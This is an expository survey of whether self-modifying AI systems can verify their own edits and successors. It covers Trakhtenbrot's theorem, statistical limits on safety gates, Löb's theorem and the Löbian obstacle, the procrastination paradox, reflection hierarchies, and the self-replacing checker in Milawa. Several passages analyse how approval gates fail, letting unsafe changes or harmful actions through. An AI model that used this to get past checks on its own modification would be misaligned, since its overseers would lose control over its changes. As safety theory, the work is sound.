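Halting alone isn't quite enough, although it is sometimes treated as if it were. Take a program that, on input *n*, runs another program *a* for *n* steps and outputs 1 if *a* has halted by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means solving the halting problem for *a*. The limit on the size of the input is needed as much as the halting.

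Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. First-order statements can refer to all the objects in a structure and the relations between them. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of the tape, and uses a statement that describes a complete run ending in a halt. Some finite table fits this description if and only if the machine halts. So the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever, and no program can list exactly those machines.

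From this he concludes that safety is decidable for any one finite system but undecidable across all possible finite hardware. He thinks a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers all of these systems, because it might turn itself into any of them.

It needs that guarantee only if its hardware can grow without limit. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and these include every version of a program that it could run. Checking all of them therefore covers every future edit the program could make on that machine. For the toy computer described earlier, with its 8-bit program area and, say, 8 bits of ordinary memory, this means following 65,536 states to see where each one leads. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant if the program can keep moving to bigger machines.

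The stronger part of his reply concerns the time and memory that checking requires. He points out that even for one fixed finite system, the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general method. Melo and colleagues admit that a million bits of memory already give 2^1,000,000 states, and that checking a computer takes a larger computer. The larger computer doesn't need much more memory. It can store the m bits of the machine it is checking and a step counter of about the same length, because a closed machine that hasn't halted after 2^m steps is repeating itself and never will. But it does need some extra memory, so no machine can check itself this way, and the time required is impractical for all but very small machines.

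Finite hardware removes the undecidability, but brute force remains impractical. A short proof may still settle whether a particular program with a billion bits of memory is safe, even though nobody could enumerate its states.

### Limits on gates that judge by appearances

A gate can also fail for statistical reasons. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a system that keeps proposing random changes to its numerical parameters. The gate classifies each change as safe or unsafe by looking at some of its features, without exhaustively running the new version. Safe and unsafe changes can have similar features, so the gate can misclassify them.

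Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and tₙ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the δₙ to add up to a finite total, so that the overall risk stays bounded, and the tₙ to add up to infinity, so that the system never stops improving.

These goals conflict if the two kinds of change overlap enough. Overlap here means that any set of features that safe changes sometimes have, unsafe changes sometimes have too. Under a further condition on how lopsided the odds can get, a standard inequality (Hölder's) gives

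tₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. If the risk falls as δₙ = 1/n² and β is 2/3, then tₙ is at most C/n^(4/3). These terms add up to about 3.6C, however long the system runs. Scrivens proves that the same thing happens whenever the risk shrinks at least as fast as some power of n above the first.

The result depends on how fast the risk falls. If it falls more slowly, as 1/(n ln²n), the total risk is still finite, but the inequality no longer implies that the total of the tₙ is finite. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier can then meet both goals in some cases. For those cases he relies on a second theorem, about a fixed number of proposals N and a total risk budget.

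The best policy in that theorem is to spread the budget evenly. Suppose the features reduce to a single number that follows a bell curve for each kind of change, with the safe curve one standard deviation higher. With a budget of 1 and 100 proposals, the gate can allow a 1% risk on each. Its threshold must then be 2.33 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, which is 1.33 above the average safe one, so only 9.24% of safe changes pass. Over the 100 proposals, the tₙ add up to 9.24. The total is 32.7 with 10,000 proposals and 87.2 with a million, so a hundred times as many proposals yields less than three times as many accepted changes.

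The gate fails because it has too little information about each change. This failure doesn't depend on self-reference or unlimited running time, and it occurs even when the proposals come from a random number generator. A gate that could run every candidate on every case that matters would avoid the problem.

Scrivens proposes an alternative that he calls a verifier. It starts from parameters known to be safe by some margin m, and uses a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance d can worsen the behaviour by at most L·d. Every change smaller than m/L is safe, so the verifier accepts those and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unsafe change, and if half of the safe changes are small enough, it accepts about 500,000 out of a million safe changes.

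He presents this as a fundamental difference between classification and verification, but the difference is in the information the two gates use. Like a classifier, the verification gate accepts a set of changes, in this case the ball of small ones. That ball escapes the theorem because it contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, which the overlap assumption rules out. A classifier that had the size of the change as a feature and knew m and L could do the same.

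The comparison also counts how many changes the system accepts, not how much it improves. If every accepted change must stay within the original ball, the system can accept half a million of them without getting far from where it started. To go further, someone has to verify a new starting point.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by adjusting 147,456 added parameters. He counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes he sampled inside the ball were safe. The verifier would have rejected the 100 he sampled outside it, but 92 of those were safe too. The guarantee depended on his estimate of L, which he made from random probes and multiplied by five for caution. When he instead calculated L from the architecture of a model with 7 billion parameters, the ball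 had room for only about two training steps.

Scrivens's theorems assume parameters that vary continuously, so they apply most naturally to neural network weights. He notes that safe and unsafe edits to program text may be separable because the text is discrete. He adds that restricting updates in advance to a region someone has already verified can also make safe and unsafe edits separable.

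## Can a system prove that its successor reasons soundly?

Requiring a proof for every edit works well as long as no edit changes the part of the program that approves edits. But a self-improving program may try to build a successor that finds proofs faster and approves further edits itself. The program can't check decisions the successor hasn't made yet, so it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this if the successor uses the same axioms, even if it is an exact copy.

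### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that meets the three conditions P1–P3 from the proof of Gödel's second theorem, and let □A mean "T proves A". The statement □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this for every A. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if T proves A.

So PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA can prove Goldbach's conjecture. PA can prove the same kind of guarantee for any statement it has already proved, but by then the guarantee is useless.

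The proof applies the diagonal lemma to get a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → A). Suppose T also proves □A → A.

1. One half of the equivalence is S → (□S → A).
2. Applying P1 once and P2 twice turns this into □S → (□□S → □A).
3. P3 supplies □S → □□S, so T proves □S → □A.
4. Combining this with the assumption □A → A gives □S → A.
5. Line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves S. By P1, T also proves □S.
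6. Lines 4 and 5 give A.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares Löb's proof to Curry's paradox, which seems to prove anything, even that there is a Santa Claus. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, there is a Santa Claus". If C is true, then what it states holds and its condition is met, so there is a Santa Claus. But that is all C states, so C is true, and there is a Santa Claus. Löb's proof replaces "true", which arithmetic can't express, with "provable". The paradox relies on inferring a statement from its truth. In Löb's proof, the assumption □A → A allows the corresponding step from "A is provable" to A.

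According to the same chapter, Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. The diagonal lemma also yields a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H, and Henkin asked whether T proves it. No consistent T proves its Gödel sentence, but the answer for H was not obvious. Since T proves □H → H, Löb's theorem implies that T proves H.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is a contradiction, ⊥. □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), it proves ⊥. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. If T proves □A → A, then T + ¬A proves that T doesn't prove A, which is equivalent to T + ¬A being consistent. Since T + ¬A proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, so T proves A.

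### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) applied the theorem to self-modification. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it, so the property repeats from one version of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor. The agents in the paper take an action only after proving that it serves their goal.

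Suppose such an agent controls the inlet valve of a water tank, and its goal is that the tank never overflows. Write Good(b) for "if b is done, the tank never overflows". The agent does b only if it finds a proof of Good(b) in T. It is considering whether to build a successor with the same rule and the same T, but a faster search for proofs. Building is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that the tank won't overflow afterwards. It can try to get one like this:

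1. From the successor's code, T proves that if the successor does b, then □Good(b). This is easy, because the code checks for a proof before it moves the valve.
2. The agent needs to show that if the successor does b, then Good(b).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, T has to prove □Good(b) → Good(b) for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Good(b) for all of those actions, including opening the inlet when the tank is full. But T also proves that this causes an overflow, so T is inconsistent.

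If T is consistent, the agent never gets past step 3, so it doesn't approve the successor. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The successor might be safe, and the designers might have good reasons to think so, but the agent can't reach that conclusion this way.

The agent could avoid step 3 by working out exactly what the successor will do in every situation and proving that each action is good. This may be feasible for a small successor, but it defeats the purpose of building a more capable one, which is to find things its predecessor didn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that approval not depend on predicting the successor's choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses this requirement as the *Vingean principle*.

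The obstacle gives the agent an odd preference for simple mechanisms over copies of itself. It can approve a float valve that closes mechanically when the water is high, because an ordinary proof about floats and levers shows that the valve is safe. It can't approve a copy of itself in the same way, because the copy's safety depends on whether the statements T proves are true.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a related model in which even leaving the code alone counts as choosing a successor. An untrusted *suggester* proposes an action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a default action. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent takes the default if the proof fails. To justify a successor of the same design, the agent would have to prove in T that whenever the successor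 has a T-proof that an action is at least as good as its default, the action really is. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, and so that the default is the worst possible policy.

One might try to get round this with a more forgiving standard. Call an action acceptable if it is good or if T proves that it is acceptable:

Acc(b) ↔ Good(b) ∨ □Acc(b).

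T now proves □Acc(b) → Acc(b) for every b directly from the definition, so the agent can trust its successor's proofs of acceptability. But by Löb's theorem, T then also proves Acc(b) for every b, so the agent approves everything, including harmful actions such as flooding the building.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares also show what goes wrong if an agent does trust an identical successor. In their example, the agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

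Suppose the agent doesn't press the button now. At the next step, it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. If it can trust that proof, the button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. The agent waits, but the next step is the same, so it waits again, and nobody ever presses the button.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the paradox is just a recursion without a base case. Each step leaves the job to the next, and nothing shows that this ever stops. If the agents had a deadline, or some other countdown that must end, the last one would have to press the button. The diagnosis is right, but the paradox remains, because an agent with the trust axiom still has a formally valid proof that waiting is fine, and no line of that proof requires a base case.

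With ordinary ZFC in place of the trust axiom, the agent can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button if pressing is its default action. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as how the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC, and any repair for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Counting down through weaker systems

A system can't prove its own soundness, but it can prove that a weaker system is sound. ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true, so an agent that uses ZFC can approve a successor that uses PA. To allow a series of such approvals, let T₀ be the base system, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection, the axioms "for all x, if Tₙ proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

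For the tank, adding Con(Tₙ) at each stage would be enough if a program can simulate the tank. If the tank overflowed at some step, Tₙ could prove it by calculation. If Tₙ also proved that the tank never overflows, Tₙ would be inconsistent. So anyone who assumes Con(Tₙ) can believe Tₙ's proofs of this kind. Goals that don't have the form "this never happens" generally need the stronger axioms.

An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor with T₆, which can approve one with T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent has only T₀, and the same argument can't justify an eighth. An agent with k layers of added axioms can justify k rewrites this way.

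Starting with infinitely many layers still allows only a finite chain of successors. An agent with all the finite layers, T_ω, can approve a successor with any finite number of layers, but it has to pick a number, and each later successor must have fewer. The same is true starting from any higher ordinal, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each step down also reduces proving power. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones. PA with one layer of the stronger axioms can prove that the player always wins, whatever the monster's height. PA alone can prove this for any particular height, but not for all heights at once.

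Fallenstein and Soares don't find the countdown a satisfactory solution, which seems a bit harsh for a program with a finite lifetime. A program making a trillion edits a second for ten billion years would make about 3 × 10²⁹ of them, so a starting index of 10³⁰, which takes 31 digits to write down, would cover them all. If T₀ proves only truths, so does every system above it. An agent that ends up with plain ZFC can still carry out nearly all the mathematics that software verification requires.

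The countdown also solves the button problem. An agent that starts with T₇ may delay pressing the button seven times, but the version with T₀ can't justify another delay, so it presses. However, an agent still can't approve a successor with the same index, because it can't prove that the successor's proofs are sound. Every rewrite therefore lowers the index by one, even if the change is trivial.

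### Can the sequence go on forever?

The agent would never run out of systems for its successors if each system could include the assumption that the next one up, rather than the next one down, is sound. The obvious definition gives each Tₙ the axioms of PA plus "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a result by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, although it looks circular because each theory is defined using the next, which hasn't been defined yet.

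The sequence exists, but its members are inconsistent. Raising every index in any proof in T₀ by one gives a proof in T₁. T₀ proves that this always works, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, T₁ is too. T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T₀ is therefore inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked the index-raising by having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each Tₙ can check this for its own n by calculation, so it does trust its successor. But none of these systems can prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. Raising all the indices at once therefore no longer works.

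The guarded theory T₀ would become inconsistent if it also had the axiom that every check succeeds, because it could then raise the indices again. T₀ therefore proves that some check fails, i.e. that ZFC is inconsistent. Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the guarded theories are consistent but unsound. An agent using one could get stuck looking for a contradiction in ZFC, like the program that took "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom.

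A better guard can't fix this, as Yudkowsky explains in a note on a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. Each theory in the sequence must therefore prove something false about the ordinary numbers.

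The button example shows why. Suppose arithmetic can describe the sequence, and agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it.

1. Tₙ proves that agent n+1 either presses or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some later agent will.
2. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so it concludes that some agent after n presses.
3. This holds for every n, so every agent has a proof that a later one will press, and none of them does.

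Each theory proves that the button eventually gets pressed, but in fact it never gets pressed. In the nonstandard models, the press happens at a "step" that comes after every finite step.

Infinite sequences become possible again if each theory accepts only some of its successor's proofs. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Fallenstein and Soares use this sequence to let each Tₙ accept its successor's proofs of statements of the form "for every step, this check passes", where a program can carry out the check. An agent that wants the tank never to overflow can therefore approve an endless series of rewrites, and none of its theories will prove anything false.

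They extend this to agents that add up utility over time, if later steps count for less and no step is worth more than 1. The claim "action a is worth at least as much as the default" compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to an infinite list of finite checks: at every step, the utility a has accumulated so far, plus the most it could still add, must be at least what the default has accumulated by any step. The claim therefore has the required form, so one agent can accept another's proof of it.

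"The button gets pressed at some time" doesn't have that form, since no finite number of checks could show it to be false. The result covers preventing something bad forever, but not achieving something good at an unspecified time. A limit returns when each system must prove something slightly stronger about its successor. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses 2-consistency, a condition stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. No program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

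### Parametric polymorphism

The second repair in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to T, which stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. The new axioms apply to every statement φ:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

T_κ here is the enlarged theory itself, and its self-trust is conditional on κ being above 0. T_κ can't prove that condition, so Löb's theorem, which rules out unconditional self-trust, doesn't apply.

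The theory is consistent if T's own axioms are true of the whole numbers. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition never holds. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ.

The agent now does b only if it can prove that b keeps the tank from overflowing for κ steps. Before building a successor with the same rule, it must prove that doing so meets this condition. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is above 0, the agent checks that building the successor is safe for one step. After that, the successor acts only on proofs of safety for κ steps, and by the new axiom such a proof guarantees safety for only κ − 1 steps. Together with the first step, that makes κ, so the agent approves. The successor can approve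 its own successor by the same argument, so the proof system never has to weaken from one generation to the next.

The designers, reasoning from outside the system, know that the proof holds for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the tank never overflows. The agent can prove only that the tank is safe for κ steps, and it can't prove that κ is greater than 0. It is hard to say what κ would mean to an agent that believed this theory, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the theory as a technical result, not as a plausible way for an AI to think.

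### A version in a working theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented an idea related to this one in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they built it mainly because people had done little practical work on modelling verification systems inside themselves. Theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie.

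Kumar and others had earlier defined one copy of HOL (inner HOL) within another (outer HOL), and used outer HOL to prove that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar added software that constructs one particular model and proves that statements have the same meaning in that model as in outer HOL. Together, the earlier proof and this software give a proof in outer HOL of "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ", for almost any φ that a user supplies.

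Because of Gödel's theorem, proving HOL sound within HOL needs an extra assumption. The assumption here is that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists, an infinite size too large to reach by taking power sets or unions of smaller sets. The sets below that size are enough to build a model of set theory, and therefore of HOL. Set theorists often make this assumption, but HOL can't prove it.

The intended use is something like an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file. In the simple design that Fallenstein and Kumar describe first, the system accepts an update if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe until the next update, and if it leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. The designers then need to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its conclusions are true. The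 repeated trust that causes the Löbian obstacle is needed only if updates may also change the replacement mechanism.

For that harder case, let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any versions it installs behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves that if such a proof exists, then LCA(t+1) implies Safe(t, v).

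Suppose the designers want the first version to be safe for three updates. Then every version it might install has to be safe for two. The required proof shows this by assuming two cardinals, and the designers have to assume three to believe the proof. After each update, one fewer cardinal can be assumed, but there is also one fewer update to cover. These changes cancel out, so every version can require the same kind of proof from the next.

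To cover any number of updates, the designers need LCA(t) for every t. This holds in some model of HOL if there is a *Mahlo cardinal*. That is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal, though Fallenstein and Kumar say it isn't unusual in set theory. Someone who doubts this assumption gets no guarantee from the proof, and the software can't settle the doubt.

The construction took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. According to MIRI, HOL's type variables, which let one definition apply to many kinds of object, caused the most important difficulty that the theory hadn't revealed. The 2015 software provides the reasoning principle, but Fallenstein and Kumar left the agent and operating system that would use it for later work. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) still lists the theory of repeated reflection as an open question.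 Amin's self-modifying interpreter requires a machine-checked proof that each edit preserves existing behaviour, which is a different test from showing that a successor's proofs are true.

### What the obstacle blocks

An agent that runs into the Löbian obstacle can still write its successor, because it has the successor's text and can execute a write instruction without proving that the successor reasons soundly. It holds back only because someone chose a rule for its actions that requires such a proof.

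Whether an agent installs its successor can depend on its default action as well as its axioms. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the agent takes the default action whenever it lacks a valid proof. If the default is to do nothing, it doesn't build the successor. But if the designers make installing the successor the default and require a proof only for departing from it, an agent with the same axioms installs the successor without having proved it sound. Whether that default is sensible depends on how much the designers already know about the successor.

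The designers can also approve the successor themselves. If they think ZFC proves only truths, they can argue that the successor is as trustworthy as the original because it acts only on ZFC proofs. ZFC can't prove that it proves only truths, but people aren't limited to what ZFC proves.

Perhaps the agent could make the same assumption. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an agent must already believe its logic is sound, or it would have no reason to act on its own proofs. This belief is outside the logic, so the agent doesn't need to prove it. If the belief covers every proof in that logic, it also covers the successor's proofs, and the obstacle no longer applies.

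This is a reasonable description of how a person might decide, and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid an agent from acting on a belief it hasn't proved. But an agent that does so has given up the rule of acting only on proof. Demski and colleagues pursue another way of relaxing the rule, with agents that weigh probabilities instead of requiring proofs.

If the belief does become part of the agent's formal reasoning, whether the resulting theory is true depends on what else it contains. A program can obtain its own code, as a quine does, so a designer might want to include both "this is my code" and "everything I prove is true". Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, shows that a theory is untrue if it states its own truth, identifies the exact program that generates it, and includes some mild further axioms. Some families of theories narrowly avoid this result by leaving out part of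 the combination.

The agent could instead apply the belief only to its original logic L, and reason with L plus "L is sound". This is safe if L is sound, and it lets the agent approve any successor that reasons in L alone. But a successor that also assumes L is sound reasons in the larger system, which the agent cannot prove sound.

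## Can a system verify a new version of its own proof checker?

A program can replace its own proof checker if it proves that the original could have proved everything the new one accepts. It doesn't have to prove that its proofs are true. The theorem prover Milawa replaces its checker this way while running, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

### How Milawa replaces its checker

Programs that are good at finding long proofs are large and complicated, so a bug can lead them to accept a false statement as proved. A checker that accepts only the most basic steps is easy to inspect, but proofs written for it are enormous. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a system built to address this problem. Davis began with a simple checker and used it to verify a more powerful one, which then verified the next.

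Milawa's soundness depends on a *kernel* of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a later version with 1,700 lines, the first 800 of which define the original proof checker. This checker confirms that every step of a proof is an axiom, an earlier theorem or the result of a basic rule. Most of the remaining code is a loop that processes commands to prove theorems and define functions.

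One of the commands is `switch`, which names a new checker that the user has already defined as a function in Milawa's logic. The kernel switches only if the current checker has already accepted a proof of the *fidelity claim*, which is roughly that whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof of s, there is a proof of s that the original checker would accept. After the switch, the kernel calls the new function to check proofs. The rest of the kernel, including the test for a switch, stays the same.

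For example, suppose the new checker lets a proof go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. The original checker needs three lines for this:

1. A ∨ B (given).
2. ¬A ∨ A (an instance of a basic rule).
3. B ∨ A (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule that A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C give B ∨ C).

Davis justified the shortcut by writing a function that turns any basic proof of A ∨ B into a basic proof of B ∨ A, and proving that its output always passes the original checker. Milawa can use the shortcut without running this function, because it is enough that the function would produce a proof.

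Davis calls the original checker Level 1. Level 2 adds 26 shortcuts of this kind, and later levels add reasoning about equality, splitting into cases, and rewriting with earlier theorems. A single step at Level 11 can apply a sequence of these methods. Level 1 checks the proof of Level 2's fidelity, Level 2 checks the proof of Level 3's, and so on. But each fidelity claim compares the new checker with Level 1, not just with its predecessor, so the standard stays the same over a long series of switches.

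Davis first worked these proofs out in ACL2, an established theorem prover, and then found them again using Milawa's own most powerful methods. Nobody has to trust ACL2 or those methods, because the lower-level checkers then checked the proofs in a more basic form. Relying on a prover to verify itself would provide little assurance here, and Davis compares it to asking someone, "Do you ever lie?"

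The fidelity claim is about a function in Milawa's logic, but the kernel runs a compiled Lisp program. If the two differed, the proof would not apply to the program that runs. The kernel therefore creates the program from the same definition as the logical function, and prevents users from redefining functions it relies on.

A new checker doesn't have to be an improvement. Davis and Myreen point out that it would be safe to install one that rejects every proof. The kernel ensures that a new checker proves only what the original could, but leaves it to the user to choose a useful one.

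### Why Löb's theorem doesn't block the switch

Let p₁ be the current checker and p₂ the proposed one, and write p[s] for "some proof of s passes p". One possible rule is to install p₂ only if p₁ proves, for every s,

p₂[s] → s.

This rule leads to the Löbian obstacle. No consistent p₁ can prove this about a checker with the same axioms, so every successor has to be weaker.

Arranging the checkers in a ring doesn't help. Suppose a proves that b is sound, and b proves that a is sound. Then a can verify that b proves "a[s] → s". Since a also proves that whatever b proves is true, a proves "a[s] → s" for every s, which Löb's theorem rules out. A longer ring fails the same way, because it can be shortened one link at a time.

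Milawa's rule instead requires p₁ to prove, for every s,

p₂[s] → p₁[s].

If p₂ is an exact copy of p₁, this is the trivial statement p₁[s] → p₁[s], so a copy is the easiest successor to approve.

The kernel never proves the remaining step, p₁[s] → s. Its code records a statement as a theorem once the current checker accepts its proof, just as the code did before any switch. The reasons to believe those theorems are the same ones the designers had for trusting the original logic and checker.

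The rule needs p₁ to be more than consistent. Suppose p₁ uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the earlier example of a consistent system that proves its own inconsistency. This system therefore proves that it can prove everything, so it proves p₁[s] for every s. Every proposed checker then passes the test, even one that accepts any string as a proof of 0=1.

The new checker p₂ proves nothing new as long as p₁ never proves that something exists when a search for it would run forever. Suppose p₂ accepts a proof of s. p₁ can confirm this by running p₂, and it then concludes from the fidelity claim that s has a p₁-proof. Under the condition on p₁, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one, so s was already provable in p₁.

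### An equivalent checker that fails the test

The rule also rejects some harmless checkers. Take a program T that runs forever, and let p₂ work exactly like p₁ with one addition. When p₂ receives a string b as a proof of s, it also runs T for as many steps as b has symbols, and accepts b if T has halted. Since T never halts, p₂ accepts the same proofs as p₁. But if T did halt, p₂ would accept a long enough string as a proof of anything.

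Approving p₂ doesn't always require p₁ to prove that T runs forever. Suppose T searches for a contradiction in p₁'s axioms. A consistent p₁ can't prove that the search never ends. But it can prove that if the search succeeds, then p₁ proves everything, and therefore p₂ still proves nothing that p₁ doesn't. So p₁ approves this p₂.

Verification fails, for example, if T searches for a contradiction in a larger system that consists of p₁'s axioms plus the statement that those axioms are consistent. To approve p₂, p₁ would have to prove that T can halt only if p₁ is inconsistent. The larger system assumes that p₁ is consistent, so it could then prove that T never halts, and hence prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the larger system would then be inconsistent. So if the larger system is consistent, p₂ is equivalent to p₁, but p₁ can't prove the equivalence.

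### Shorter proofs, but no new theorems

Davis and Myreen constructed one moderately difficult proof at each level to measure what the higher levels gain. They give the proof's size in *conses*, the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Checker | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| Level 5 | 1,049 | 3,120 |
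| Level 7 | 222 | 1,874 |
| Level 9 | 129 | 440 |
| Level 11 | 27 | 163 |

Checking the proof takes nearly nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. Level 5 is slower than Level 4 on this proof, so a new level doesn't always speed up checking. The Level 1 version was never checked because the computer ran out of memory while constructing it.

In principle, every theorem of Level 11 is also a theorem of Level 1. The switches therefore don't overcome incompleteness, and a Gödel sentence of the original logic remains unprovable unless someone adds an axiom. The practical gain can still be large, because a theorem whose Level 1 proof is too long for any available computer may have a Level 11 proof that fits.

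If Level 1 had a bug that let it prove a false statement, the fidelity claim would allow Level 11 to prove that statement too. The bug could also let Level 1 accept a false fidelity claim. Davis puts the point more positively, noting that trusting Level 11 requires trusting only Level 1.

Davis checked the whole 8.4-gigabyte collection of proofs on several machines and Lisp systems to guard against computer errors. Complete runs took between 19 hours and 13 days. Some Lisp systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

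### Proving the first checker sound

Someone still has to establish that Level 1 is sound, and Milawa can't do this in its own logic. In 2014, Myreen and Davis, in an earlier paper titled *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, did it in HOL4, whose higher-order logic is considerably stronger than Milawa's. Their proof has three parts:

- The axioms and rules of Milawa's logic lead only to true statements.
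- The kernel's source code follows those rules.
- The software that runs the kernel executes the code correctly.

The last part is unusual because most theorem provers run on large programming-language systems that nobody has verified. Myreen and Davis instead ran Milawa on Jitawa, a small Lisp system they had written and verified for the purpose. They combined the three parts to prove that Milawa's x86 machine code, given any input, either stops with an error message or outputs only true theorems.

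This theorem also covers every switch Milawa might make. Myreen and Davis proved that the kernel's test for the fidelity claim is enough to keep the current checker faithful to the logic, so nobody has to repeat the HOL4 proof after a switch. The theorem also rules out proofs of false fidelity claims, since the logic proves only truths.

Davis and Myreen's theorem would still hold if Jitawa stopped with an error every time, so they ran Milawa through its whole series of switches on Jitawa. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a leading Lisp system, and finished without an error.

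The work uncovered two bugs, neither of which seems to allow a false theorem to be proved. One was an omission from the table that records how many inputs each function takes. The other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists, which could have caused unpredictable behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system. Both were in the main text of Davis's dissertation, and several careful readers had missed them.

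Davis and Myreen acknowledge that a sceptic could still have many doubts. HOL4 might have a bug, or their definition of truth for Milawa's statements might not be the one they intended. They might have described the processor wrongly, and the operating system almost certainly has bugs. Programming and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years, and they expect a mainstream theorem prover would be considerably harder.

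### What current proof assistants prove about themselves

Lean is a proof assistant that many mathematicians use to check their work. In Lean and similar systems, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the program has that type. Lean's official checker is written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, written in Lean itself. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the C++ checker and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

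Because the new checker is a Lean program, Lean can also prove theorems about it. The goal is to prove that whatever the checker accepts follows from the written rules of Lean's type theory. Like Milawa's fidelity claim, such a proof would not establish that the rules themselves are sound. Carneiro notes that, because of Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove anything that implies its own soundness unless it makes further assumptions.

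Under Lean's rules, the checker isn't even guaranteed to finish, because some expressions send it into an endless loop. Even if it did always finish, proving so would probably require assumptions as strong as Lean itself. Carneiro's checker therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, which ensures that it always halts. That limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

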